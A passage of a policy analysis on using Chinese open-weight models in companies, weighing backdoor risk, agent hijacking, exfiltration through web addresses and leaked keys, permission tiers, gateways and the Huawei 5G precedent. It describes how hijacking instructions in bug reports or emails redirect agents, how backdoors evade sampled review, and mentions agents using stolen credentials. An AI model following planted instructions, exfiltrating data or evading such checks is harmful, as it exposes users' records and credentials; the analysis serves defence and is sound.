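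A backdoor that targets one ticket is much harder to catch by sampling. Suppose a political exile writes that someone has broken into her account, and her name causes the model to summarize her ticket as a request for help changing her password. The 1 percent sample has a 99 percent chance of missing that summary, and the next day's sample won't help because the ticket won't be in it. To have a 95 percent chance of including the summary, reviewers would have to read 237,500 tickets a day. At one minute each, that would take almost 500 people working eight-hour days, compared with about five for the 1 percent sample.

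Reading only the tickets where a single error could do serious harm would cost much less. If 1,000 customers a day report stolen accounts, threats or large missing payments, two people could read every message in full. The company should pick out these tickets by the category the customer chose or by words in the original message, because it would miss the exile's ticket if it relied on the model's summaries.

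Employees could still miss a targeted error outside those categories, but the loss would probably be smaller. Many customers would also complain about a useless reply, which adds a check beyond random sampling. Complaints offer little protection to people who never learn that a summary influenced a decision about them, such as rejected job applicants.

### Which offline uses deserve the lowest level

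| Offline use | Suitable level |
|---|---|
| Summaries of manuals, trade news or sports reports, with the original at hand | 1 |
| Labels for routine messages, where a mistake only causes a delay | 1 |
| Support-ticket summaries | 1 for routine questions; 2 for stolen accounts, threats and large payments, with a person reading every original |
| Summaries of reporting on China, human rights or foreign policy | 2, with regular comparison against the originals |
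| Summaries that a program or agent acts on, or that train another model | The level of the program, agent or second model |
| Labels that clear payments, people or files with no other check | 5 |

The uses in the first two rows belong at the lowest level even though nobody can rule out a backdoor, because a saboteur would gain little and the user could recover from an error. Level 2 is a cautious choice for political summaries, because the studies of slant mostly asked models questions, and a model may omit fewer facts when it is given them.

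Researchers could test that directly by writing news reports that each contain one important fact, such as the arrest of 14 strikers. Each report would have two versions that differ only in whether the events happened in China or Vietnam. Local copies of Chinese and American models would summarize both versions, and readers who didn't know which model wrote each summary would check whether it included the important fact. With about 550 reports per model, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between omission rates of 4 and 8 percent. They could also compare the two versions to see whether a model omitted more when the subject was China, but detecting that smaller difference reliably would take more reports.

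Karkehabadi and colleagues offer a way to automate part of the checking. They change one fact in the source, keep the summary fixed, and measure the drop in the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The drop should be larger if the summary covers the fact than if it omits it. The score is still not reliably steady when only the wording changes, so human readers would have to confirm the results.

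That experiment wouldn't find a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the reports. To measure that risk, one team could plant backdoors in some copies of a ticket summarizer, and another could run the company's usual checks on all the copies for a month. The second team wouldn't know which copies were sabotaged. Some backdoors would alter 25 tickets a day, and others would alter only one customer's tickets. If complaints and the checks exposed even the single-customer backdoors before they did serious harm, the company could move reports of stolen accounts to level 1. If not, someone should keep reading all of those tickets in full.

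## How much tools, credentials and autonomy add to the risk

A summarizer without tools can do harm only if a person or another program acts on its output. A coding agent can itself edit files, run commands and log in to other systems. Each new permission makes a new kind of harm possible, and most also remove a check that would have come before it.

### From a suggested line to a live system

A model that only suggests code can put a flaw in a few lines. The programmer decides whether to accept each suggestion, and the flaw still has to get past the company's tests and a colleague's review.

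An agent that edits a repository, where a program's code and its history are stored, can change dozens of files before anyone reviews them. It can also change the tests that would have exposed a flaw, or the build scripts, which a server runs automatically, often using the server's own passwords. A reviewer focused on the program itself may miss a changed build script. The company can prevent much of this by requiring separate approval for changes to tests and build scripts.

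Once the agent can run commands, its actions take effect before anyone reviews them. With credentials, it can copy a customer database or log in to another machine, and the finished code may show no sign of either. Ordinary mistakes also become more dangerous. Models sometimes write code that relies on a nonexistent software package. If the model only suggests the code, the program fails and the programmer notices. An agent that can run commands may try to install the missing package and receive malware from an attacker who has already registered that name.

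An agent that operates infrastructure can create accounts, change permissions, and delete backups and logs. Its changes reach customers without the usual trial run, and the company may be unable to recover if the agent deletes the backups.

| Permission | New act | Check the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest code | Put a flaw in a few lines | None yet: a programmer accepts each suggestion |
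| Edit a repository | Change many files, including tests and build scripts | A person's look at each line as it goes in |
| Run commands with credentials | Install software, read passwords, send data, log in elsewhere | Review before the act takes effect |
| Operate infrastructure | Create accounts, cut off users, delete backups and logs | A trial run before the change reaches customers, and sometimes the means to recover |

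Kimi K3's simulated network attack, mentioned earlier, gives some idea of what an agent could do from inside a company's network. In the newest official evaluation of a Kimi model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. The steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exercise began with the attacker already inside the network, and an infrastructure agent has that kind of access from its first day.

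K3 attacked because the testers told it to, and the simulated network had no defenders and a route built for the attack. The leading American models got further, so the result supports limiting what any capable agent can reach rather than preferring American ones.

### Three explanations for a bad test result

A model can do badly on a security test because its developer sabotaged it, because censorship training had a side effect, or because the developer did too little to make it secure. These explanations predict different results and would justify different restrictions.

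| Explanation | Results it predicts | Restriction it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Well-hidden flaws, mainly for users whom the Chinese state would want to attack | Excluding the developer's models from every use with valuable access, and other Chinese developers' models too if the state ordered the sabotage |
| Side effect of censorship training | Refusals and worse work on subjects that Chinese censors restrict, probably more often in Chinese | Keeping the affected models away from those subjects, with a security review of any code they write for the groups concerned |
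| Weak security training | Insecure code, and obedience to malicious instructions, whatever the subject | A minimum test result for every model that gets tools, including American ones |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

### Agent hijacking

CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into material that an agent may read. The model receives both its user's request and this material as text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if the user had written them. For example, an attacker could file a bug report that instructs a coding agent to send its configuration file, including passwords, to an outside address "for diagnostics". The attacker doesn't need any influence over the model's training.

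In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so hosting the model domestically would not remove the weakness.

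How much a ratio of 12 matters depends on the underlying rates and how often attackers try. Suppose that a DeepSeek agent follows 12 percent of malicious instructions, that an American agent follows 1 percent, and that each attempt is independent.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds, DeepSeek agent | Same chance, American agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

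The choice of model matters a lot to a company that attackers rarely target, but a company that faces hundreds of attempts needs to contain the agent whichever model it chooses. In a later competition that CAISI described, attackers made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and hijacked each at least once.

Hijacking may also be a bigger danger than sabotage by the developer. Using the earlier figures for the foreign coding agent (a 2 percent chance of a backdoor and a 30 percent chance of its trigger arriving), the yearly chance of sabotage is 0.6 percent. At the rates assumed here, a single attempt to hijack the DeepSeek agent is 20 times as likely to succeed as sabotage is to happen in a year.

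Weak security training is the best explanation for the DeepSeek result. CAISI's testers supplied the malicious instructions, so the agents did not need a secret trigger. R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A Chinese saboteur would gain little from a weakness that any criminal could exploit, and censorship training would not obviously make a model follow instructions in a stranger's email. The result justifies keeping these DeepSeek models out of agents that read outside material and hold credentials, but not banning them from summarizing manuals offline.

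#### GLM-5.2

A later test suggests that the weakness belongs to particular models, not to Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested agents in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. Testers tried 31 publicly known attacks, then used the most effective one for each model to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

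CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, though on only one malicious task. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The American models had their developers' protective filters switched on. The open-weight models had no added filters, though a company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own. The test therefore compares the models as customers would normally get them, and does not show how much of the American advantage comes from the filters.

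DeepSeek and Z.ai are subject to the same Chinese laws, so those laws alone can't explain why Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted the known attacks so well. A minimum test result would allow GLM-5.2 to do some jobs that R1-0528 should not do. A company considering GLM-5.2 should still run its own tests, because F5 Labs used different attacks and gave the model a low score for resisting manipulation. The Kimi K3 assessment did not cover hijacking, so a company can't use it to decide whether to give K3 access to its email.

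In both official evaluations, the Chinese models also helped testers who asked them to develop attacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten such tasks, and K3's safeguards did not stop K3 from helping. Weak security training, or a decision not to train the models to refuse, is enough to explain this. These results would support limits on who can get such models, but not on how an honest company uses them.

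### Political words and insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether political subjects affect the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. The researchers ran the released weights, so the filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and added a short description of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the model's general instructions. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of these instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

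The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security. Another language model graded the code on a five-point scale. To check the grader, a person graded 85 replies by the same rules, and the grader was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases without any of these descriptions. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose by about 8 percentage points, to 27.2 percent. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 replies. If the 19 percent baseline also comes from 250, the true increase could be from about 1 to 16 percentage points. CrowdStrike also picked the Tibet example from many, and striking examples tend to overstate an effect. But the company found statistically significant increases for several phrases, including ones about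 Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, and it is unlikely that those subjects would all show increases by chance.

CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, and the model built one with an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. Each time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the website had severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced some flaws, but much milder ones.

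Sabotage is a poor explanation for this pattern. An open administrator's page helps every attacker, not only Chinese ones, and the code in one of CrowdStrike's examples was not valid. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, which would draw attention to the subject a saboteur wanted to exploit. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party's positions led it to associate these groups with something bad, which affected its code.

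The censorship explanation is reasonable, but CrowdStrike did not test it. Researchers could retrain a copy of R1 to remove its censorship, as Nous Research did with Qwen, and run the same prompts. If the extra flaws disappeared, the explanation would be much stronger. Weak security training can account for the baseline 19 percent of replies that were vulnerable, but not for the increase.

The result justifies not using R1 to write code for the affected groups. A company could also leave irrelevant details about its customers out of its prompts. But a bakery that wants a website has more reason to worry about the 19 percent baseline, because it needs to review all the code whether or not the prompt contains a political trigger.

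CrowdStrike found a similar, often stronger bias in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Llama is American, so a rule based only on the origin of the initial weights would not cover this model. An AI bill of materials should therefore also list any models whose answers were used as training data.

### Booz Allen's study and its critics

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, examines whether Chinese models write worse code for the American government. It compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the same coding tasks, with and without an instruction that the model was writing for a US government agency. The table shows how much the instruction changed each model's vulnerability score, and Fox News reports which increase belonged to which Chinese model.

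| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

These percentages compare each model with itself, so they do not show which model wrote the safest code. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's. That is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models produced less secure code in general.

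#### How strong the evidence is

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports that refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs to be scored for vulnerabilities, an average of about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and 27 versions of the instructions. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times, but the published percentages have no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's 5 percent increase is more than noise. Refusals could also have distorted the comparison, because a model that refused more of the difficult tasks under one instruction would appear to write safer code under it.

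Some of the claims about refusals are also too strong. The researchers wrote 20 requests for tools that American agencies might want, some aimed at China and some at Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese developer's model refused the China version "in all cases" and complied with the Russia version. But in Booz Allen's own chart, no model's average refusal rate is above 80 percent. Two of the listed China requests, for a whistleblower app and a Uyghur communications app, also have no Russian counterpart.

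Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts contained unnecessary political and institutional keywords, and that a real government employee probably wouldn't write that way. He also thought Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to support its causal claims or to generalize about Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in security testing.

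Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice". He partly answered Olejnik's objection by pointing out that an agent may learn who it is working for without being told. Code files often begin with a licence notice that names the company or agency that owns them. The more files an agent can read, the more likely it is to come across words that affect its work.

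It is also unclear how far the results apply to self-hosted copies. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the researchers used the Chinese models online rather than on their own machines, although the company's report lists both cloud and locally hosted access. Heim said models used online may be more prone to bias.

#### What could explain the results

Sabotage would explain the Qwen result better than CrowdStrike's, because the American government is an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. A state order to all Chinese developers would not easily explain why Kimi's code stayed the same, though one developer could have acted alone. Heim thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers deliberately and suspected they were a side effect of political training.

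The censorship explanation also has a weakness here, because Chinese censors restrict discussion of Falun Gong but not of an American agency's staff database. Kimi refused politically sensitive requests too, yet its code did not get worse. Results in Chinese would help test the explanation. When CAISI tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. Booz Allen ran prompts in both languages but based its published findings on the English ones.

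Weak security training could explain part of the increase if Qwen wrote longer and more complicated programs when the request came from a federal agency. Longer programs have more places for mistakes, so the researchers could check this by counting flaws per thousand lines. They also had an instruction that named a Chinese government agency, but their charts do not compare the code written for the two agencies. If Qwen's code got equally worse for both, sabotage of American users would be a much less likely explanation.

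Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. For sensitive code at other companies, it would accept untrusted foreign models after independent testing, with contractual controls and continuous monitoring. It promotes its own ability to evaluate foreign models, so it has a commercial interest in demand for such tests. Its results are a good reason to keep Qwen3-Coder away from government code until someone explains the 130 percent increase, but they don't justify the same restriction on Kimi K2.5, which scored better than Claude overall.

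### No study has shown a deliberate backdoor

None of these studies or official evaluations shows a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Booz Allen writes that it has no proof the flaws were intentional, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that anyone deliberately trained a model to write insecure code. Both found that a few words could make code worse on average, which resembles a backdoor but can happen without one.

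Convincing evidence would include a trigger that reliably produced the same exploitable flaw, such as a login page that accepted one secret password. Someone other than the developer might have planted the trigger, so investigators would also need to find it in the developer's original release and link it to the developer's training data or staff.

Without evidence of sabotage, a ban has to rest on the possibility of sabotage, which tests cannot rule out. The models' demonstrated weaknesses are that they write insecure code and obey malicious instructions. These are better reasons for security tests and limited permissions than for a ban.

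### Sensitive data and a way out

Access to sensitive data needs separate limits from the power to change things. An assistant that can read every patient's file and send email can expose all the files in one afternoon, even if it can't edit any of them. Being unable to edit the files may make it look safer than an agent that can rewrite an internal website.

A model can steal data only if it can read the data, something triggers the theft, such as a backdoor or an instruction in a document, and there is an outside connection to send the data through. An assistant on a machine with no outside connection can therefore work with very sensitive files at level 2. The level 2 limit on access still matters, because without it the assistant could show one employee another's medical records.

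Network access makes data theft possible even if the agent seems able only to read. To open a web page, the agent sends the page's address to the site's server, and that address can contain stolen text. Requests for images or software packages can carry stolen text in the same way. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites helps, but not if the list includes a file-sharing or code-hosting site where the attacker can open an account.

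Passwords and keys are especially easy to steal because they are short. An agent that can fit 2,000 characters into each web address would need about five million requests to send a ten-gigabyte database, and a traffic limit would probably stop it. A 40-character key fits into a single request, and the attacker can then use it to copy the database from somewhere else. Stolen credentials also helped OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face. Keys that expire after a few minutes would limit the damage, provided the agent can't use them to create longer-lasting ones.

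| | No way out | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Little to steal | Little to steal, but an attacker may misuse the connection |
| Private records | Main risk is showing them to the wrong employee | Large leak possible |
| Passwords and keys | Little use to an outsider unless someone carries them out | One short message may open other systems |

A coding agent on an isolated machine could also leak a secret later, by copying a key into a program that the company then publishes. The company should scan the agent's output for keys before anyone moves it, and should keep real keys off the machine unless the agent needs them.

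These limits matter for American models too, because any agent can be hijacked. A foreign model could still do many useful jobs under them. It could read private records without a network connection, or search the web without access to private records. It should not do both in the same session, because an instruction on a web page could then make it send the records to an attacker.

### The largest step in risk

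For most companies, the risk rises most when an agent that has only drafted changes gets live credentials and open network access. Until then, a person can stop a bad change before it takes effect. Afterwards, one malicious instruction can lead to immediate theft or damage, and an attacker can use stolen credentials to spread the harm to systems the agent was never supposed to use.

In the earlier illustrative figures, the largest increase in risk seems to come from the move to infrastructure instead. If the model has a backdoor, the expected loss rises 50-fold from the restricted coding agent to the one with wide access, and another 80-fold from there to the infrastructure agent. Wide access raises the amount at stake tenfold and makes sabotage five times as likely to get past the safeguards. The move to infrastructure raises the amount at stake 50-fold but makes sabotage only 1.6 times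 as likely to get through. At a company where an infrastructure failure would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, that move would raise the expected loss only eightfold. For a power network, it could easily be the largest increase.

No published comparison has measured these steps with models from different countries. Researchers could give five Chinese and five American open-weight models, each from a different developer, the same bugs to fix in a test company's software. Every model would use the same agent program, with either the same added filters or no added filters. They would repeat the work with each of the four sets of permissions and plant the same malicious instructions in the files. They would count exploitable flaws, successful hijackings and stolen test passwords.

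Some files would carry a licence notice from an American agency, others from a Chinese agency or an ordinary shop. Flaws that appeared mainly in the American agency's code would strengthen the case for sabotage. Flaws that clustered around censored subjects, and went away after retraining, would point to censorship. If a model did equally badly for everyone, weak security training would be the most likely cause. The researchers would need about 410 independent replies for each of the two versions compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase as large as the one CrowdStrike found for Tibet.

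Testing several developers from each country matters even more than running many prompts. Booz Allen's study included only one American model, Claude, so nobody can separate the effect of American origin from Claude's particular qualities. If origin made no difference, Claude would have a one-in-five chance of ranking first among five models. With five models from each country, all the American models would rank ahead of all the Chinese ones by chance only once in 252 trials. The same experiment would show whether removing an agent's passwords prevents more harm than switching to an American model.

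## Whether a permitted use stays within its limits

The strongest objection to a tiered rule is that taking away an agent's passwords reduces the risk only until someone gives them back. An official may approve a Chinese model for offline summaries, but companies keep changing their software, and someone can later connect the model to a tool. A buyer can also install a product without knowing which model it contains, and a company can come to rely on a model so heavily that it stops enforcing its own limits. The three companies that House investigators examined, Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, help to show how serious each problem is.

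### Tools added after approval

A language model only produces text, and the program around it determines whether anything happens as a result. A programmer can turn a summarizer into an agent by changing only that program. The model's file, name and hash stay the same, so a company that checks only whether a model is on its approved list won't notice the change.

Suppose a company approves an isolated model to summarize support tickets, and employees then ask for three improvements.

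| Request | Reason | What the model can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's orders | Summaries lack context | Read private records |
| Open links in tickets | Customers send links to product pages | Send text out of the company inside a web address |
| Issue refunds of up to $50 | Employees approve nearly all of them anyway | Act without approval |

Each request sounds reasonable, but the first two together give the model private records and a way to send them out. A reviewer who considered the link tool separately could easily miss this. With eight tools, there are 28 pairs to consider.

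Small increases also add up. In the earlier illustrative figures, the infrastructure agent's expected loss was 48,000 times the summarizer's. If a reviewer accepts any change that at most doubles the expected loss, 16 approvals could raise the summarizer's expected loss above the infrastructure agent's. The reviewer should therefore compare each request with the original limit, not with the previously approved version.

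Some evidence suggests that coding agents' jobs grow over time. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that Anysphere builds from its engineers' coding sessions. Tasks in the benchmark's third version involve changing more than twice as many files and lines of code as tasks in earlier versions. The team writes that developers increasingly ask agents to handle long-running commands, monitor experiments and analyse data. But the team also wants the benchmark to stay difficult, so the growth may partly reflect its choice of tasks. Bigger tasks also don't always need more permissions.

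Airbnb's use is closest to what a tiered rule is meant to allow. The company runs adapted Qwen models on American servers for a customer-service assistant and summaries. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb said its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that its arrangement with American providers keeps data and operations "separate and protected".

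This shows that a large company can use a Chinese model to serve its customers and still control where the model runs. But that control doesn't determine what the assistant can do, since one that explains the refund policy and one that issues refunds can run on the same server. Customers also write much of what a service assistant reads, which exposes it to hijacking. Airbnb's case supports setting restrictions by use for the work its assistant does now, but it doesn't show whether those limits would hold if the company wanted the assistant to do more.

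### A Chinese model inside an American product

Anysphere did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn had monitored traffic from Cursor, Anysphere's coding program, and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". According to VentureBeat, Fynn said that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection, and Anysphere quickly blocked it again. The company confirmed the connection to Kimi, and Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that not mentioning it had been a mistake.

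The discovery depended on luck. Fynn would not have found the answer this way if Anysphere had blocked the inspection from the start or named the model "composer-2-fast".

Composer 2 also does much more than summarize text offline. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which does name Kimi K2.5, explains that the model can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. A company that allowed Chinese models only for offline summaries could have broken its own rule as soon as its programmers switched to Composer 2. Checking the supplier would not have revealed this, because Anysphere is American and, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Cursor accessed Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

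This case counts against setting restrictions by use, because customers can't apply stricter limits to a Chinese model they don't know they have. Hidden models, like renamed ones, are just as much a problem for a blanket ban. But a rule that kept every coding agent away from live passwords would have covered Composer 2 regardless of who trained it. Hidden derivatives are therefore a good reason to set minimum limits for all agents and add stricter ones for foreign models.

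Even after disclosure, people can disagree about whether a derivative is Chinese. Lee Robinson, an Anysphere vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. A rule that counted a model as Chinese only if most of the computing was Chinese would have exempted Composer 2. But the base model matters even when it accounts for a small share of the work, because a backdoor doesn't shrink in proportion to later training, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that one can survive it.

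The federal government had a less dangerous surprise in September 2026, when the Federal Register's website, which publishes proposed regulations, offered a Qwen tool for searching public comments. The Straits Times' *US government website used AI search tool from China* reports that the site removed the tool on September 16, around the time that posts about it appeared on social media. Reporters could not establish when the site had added it.

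The comments were already public, and Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, saw no immediate cybersecurity risk, although he said this depended on how Alibaba had trained the model. Moolenaar responded that no federal entity should use a Chinese model. A tiered rule could reasonably have allowed the search tool, but only if somebody had recorded what it was and what it could access.

### Reliance that makes removal expensive

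The House investigators learned that DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models. The company could have stopped using most of them immediately, but it needed about six months to replace one.

Some of DoorDash's uses are more sensitive than summarizing. Co-founder Andy Fang said in July 2026 that the company had added Kimi K2.6 to its internal code review system and that the system performed better than with American models alone, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. As with the email filter discussed earlier, this use is much safer if Kimi can only add warnings than if its approval alone can release code, which would be a level 5 use.

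Relying on a model weakens a tiered rule even if nobody worries about national dependence on China. The rule's final penalty is removing the model, and a company will hesitate to do that if it takes six months. On the earlier figures, a coding agent with wide access has an expected loss of $3 million a year if its model contains a backdoor. Keeping the agent for six months after discovering the backdoor would cost about $1.5 million on average, compared with about $58,000 for a week. The company could switch the agent off immediately, but it would then have to work without one until a replacement was ready. A manager facing that choice has a strong incentive to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

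In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predicts that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs. DoorDash is a partial counterexample because, unlike many companies, it knew which Chinese models it had approved and how long they would take to remove.

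A tiered rule could make replacement time a condition of approval. The slowest replacement matters more than the average. If 24 models took a day each to replace and the last took 180 days, the average would be about eight days, but the company would still need six months to stop using Chinese models. The rule could bar new permissions for any model until the company had shown that it could replace that model within, say, 30 days.

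### Remedies and their gaps

#### An AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials, which the House chairmen recommend, would have helped Cursor's customers most. A useful entry for Composer 2 would record that Moonshot trained the base model, Anysphere retrained it and Fireworks AI hosted it. Anyone with a stricter rule for Chinese models would then have known to apply it to Composer 2.

The list is only as reliable as the suppliers who fill it in. If a product passes through four companies and each has a 90 percent chance of reporting the model's origin correctly, the final buyer gets the right answer about 66 percent of the time. A hash can't settle a doubtful case, because retraining changes the weights and therefore the hash. Investigators who have both sets of weights can look for similarities, but a customer who uses a model online never receives its weights. Buyers can at least write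 the disclosure into the contract and require the supplier to pay for a replacement if the disclosure proves false.

A bill of materials also lists components without their permissions, so the ticket summarizer's entry would not change if someone let it issue refunds. The company needs a second record for each use that lists the model's tools, data and credentials, and the people or programs that receive its output.

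The Trump administration has considered a simpler kind of disclosure. Hindustan Times reports that companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, and that officials hope this will discourage companies from using them. As reported, the plan would not require companies to say what each model can access, so it could embarrass careful users as much as reckless ones. Companies also could not have disclosed the Chinese model inside Composer 2 if they did not know it was there.

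#### Permissions enforced outside the model

Telling a model never to issue refunds is a weak safeguard, because a hijacked or sabotaged model may not follow the instruction. A stronger safeguard is to put a separate program, called a gateway, between the model and its tools. The gateway checks each action the model requests against a list of actions allowed for that use. If the action is allowed, the gateway supplies the password and carries out the action. The gateway never gives the model the password, so the model can't leak it.

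DoorDash's approach has a similar purpose. According to Uren, the company told the investigators that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted" and relies on several overlapping safeguards. These precautions don't depend on the model being honest or on DoorDash knowing who trained it.

A gateway is much less useful if one item on its list is too broad. Permission to run commands, which Composer 2 has, can let an agent do almost anything the user's account can do on the machine. The company then has to restrict the machine itself, including its files, accounts and network connections.

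Actions that are harmless individually can also do damage in large numbers. An agent that may issue refunds of up to $50 could give away $1 million overnight in 20,000 refunds. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop it after 100 refunds of that size. The gateway should therefore count actions as well as check each one.

A gateway can hold a model to its limits, but it can't stop an employee under deadline pressure from adding another tool to the model's approved list. The company still has to control who can change those limits.

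#### Re-approval when access changes

A company can control those changes by approving each combination of model, data, tools and recipients instead of the model alone. If it approves Qwen with a particular set of data, tools and recipients, changing any of them requires a new approval. A new version of the model should also require one. The gateway can enforce this by blocking any combination that has no current approval.

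Reviewing every change would take a lot of work. A company with 200 uses that each change once a month would have 2,400 reviews a year. At two hours each, they would take 4,800 hours, more than two people's full working time. Tired reviewers would probably start approving everything. The company could let software approve changes that keep a use within its level, such as a new format for the summaries. A person would review only changes that raise the level or that give one use both private records and a connection to the outside. If those made up 5 percent of the changes, reviewing them would take 240 hours a year.

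A supplier can change a product without telling the customer, for example by adding a tool to an online service or replacing the model behind it. Contracts can require notice, and reviewing approvals when they expire can catch some unreported changes. If approvals expire every six months and each review is thorough, an unreported change made at a random time would go undetected for three months on average. That may be acceptable for a summarizer but is far too long for an agent with administrator credentials.

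#### An interface that makes models replaceable

Many models accept requests in much the same format, so a company can write its software to switch models by changing one setting. It could keep a tested second model ready and use it for a day every few months to check that the switch works. This is the most direct remedy for reliance on a foreign model, and it would also help if an American supplier raised its prices or withdrew a model.

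It helps less when a company has retrained the model. To move Composer to a new base, Anysphere would probably have to repeat much of the training that used three-quarters of the computing. It could reuse its training tasks, its tests and its method for choosing a base. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says the team compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted the company's own code, and how well they kept track of a program's state. Anysphere could also switch to SpaceX's Grok models, which it has helped train, as Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* notes.

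The same interface can make permissions harder to control. If an agent is approved to use an American model, someone who wants to save money could switch it to a Chinese one by changing the same setting, and the agent would keep all its passwords. The gateway should check both which model a request comes from and what the request is for.

### Britain's line for Huawei

Governments have tried to limit suppliers by use before, in 5G mobile networks. On January 28, 2020, the British government decided to exclude suppliers it considered high-risk, above all Huawei, from the core of those networks, the central systems that identify customers and direct their traffic. It also excluded them from safety-critical networks and sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. It let them supply up to 35 percent of the access network, which connects phones to the core through masts and antennas.

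Keeping Huawei out of the core limited the damage its equipment could do, and the cap limited how much Britain relied on it. The country's National Cyber Security Centre thought it could manage the remaining risk, partly because British specialists had been examining Huawei's products at a dedicated centre since 2010.

Australia had already rejected this approach. Mike Burgess, then head of the Australian Signals Directorate, argued in 2018 that the distinction between core and edge would collapse in 5G networks, so a threat anywhere in a network would threaten all of it. British officials thought operators could still keep the sensitive functions separate from the rest.

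Britain abandoned its line for 5G less than six months later, but officials gave a different reason from Burgess's. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the new equipment's security. On July 14 Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove it all by the end of 2027.

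Politics probably mattered too. The United States had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, and in March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had voted against their own government over the issue. Still, the official reason for abandoning the line was not that operators had moved Huawei's equipment into forbidden places. The line was never really tested either, because the January decision gave operators three years to comply and the government replaced it long before then.

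Britain kept the distinction in its fixed-line broadband networks. In October 2022 the government gave operators legally binding instructions to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027, but only limited it to 35 percent of full-fibre access networks. Operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the core, almost a year longer than originally planned.

European governments kept a similar distinction. The toolbox for 5G security that EU member states agreed in January 2020 recommends restricting high-risk suppliers, and excluding them where necessary, from "key assets" such as core functions, the systems that manage the network, and access functions. The toolbox is not binding, so countries have drawn the line in different places. In 2024 Germany agreed with its operators that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026. In the access and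 transport networks, Germany treats the software that controls an antenna as more sensitive than the antenna. Operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' critical management software there, but they can keep much of the hardware.

### How far AI models resemble installed equipment

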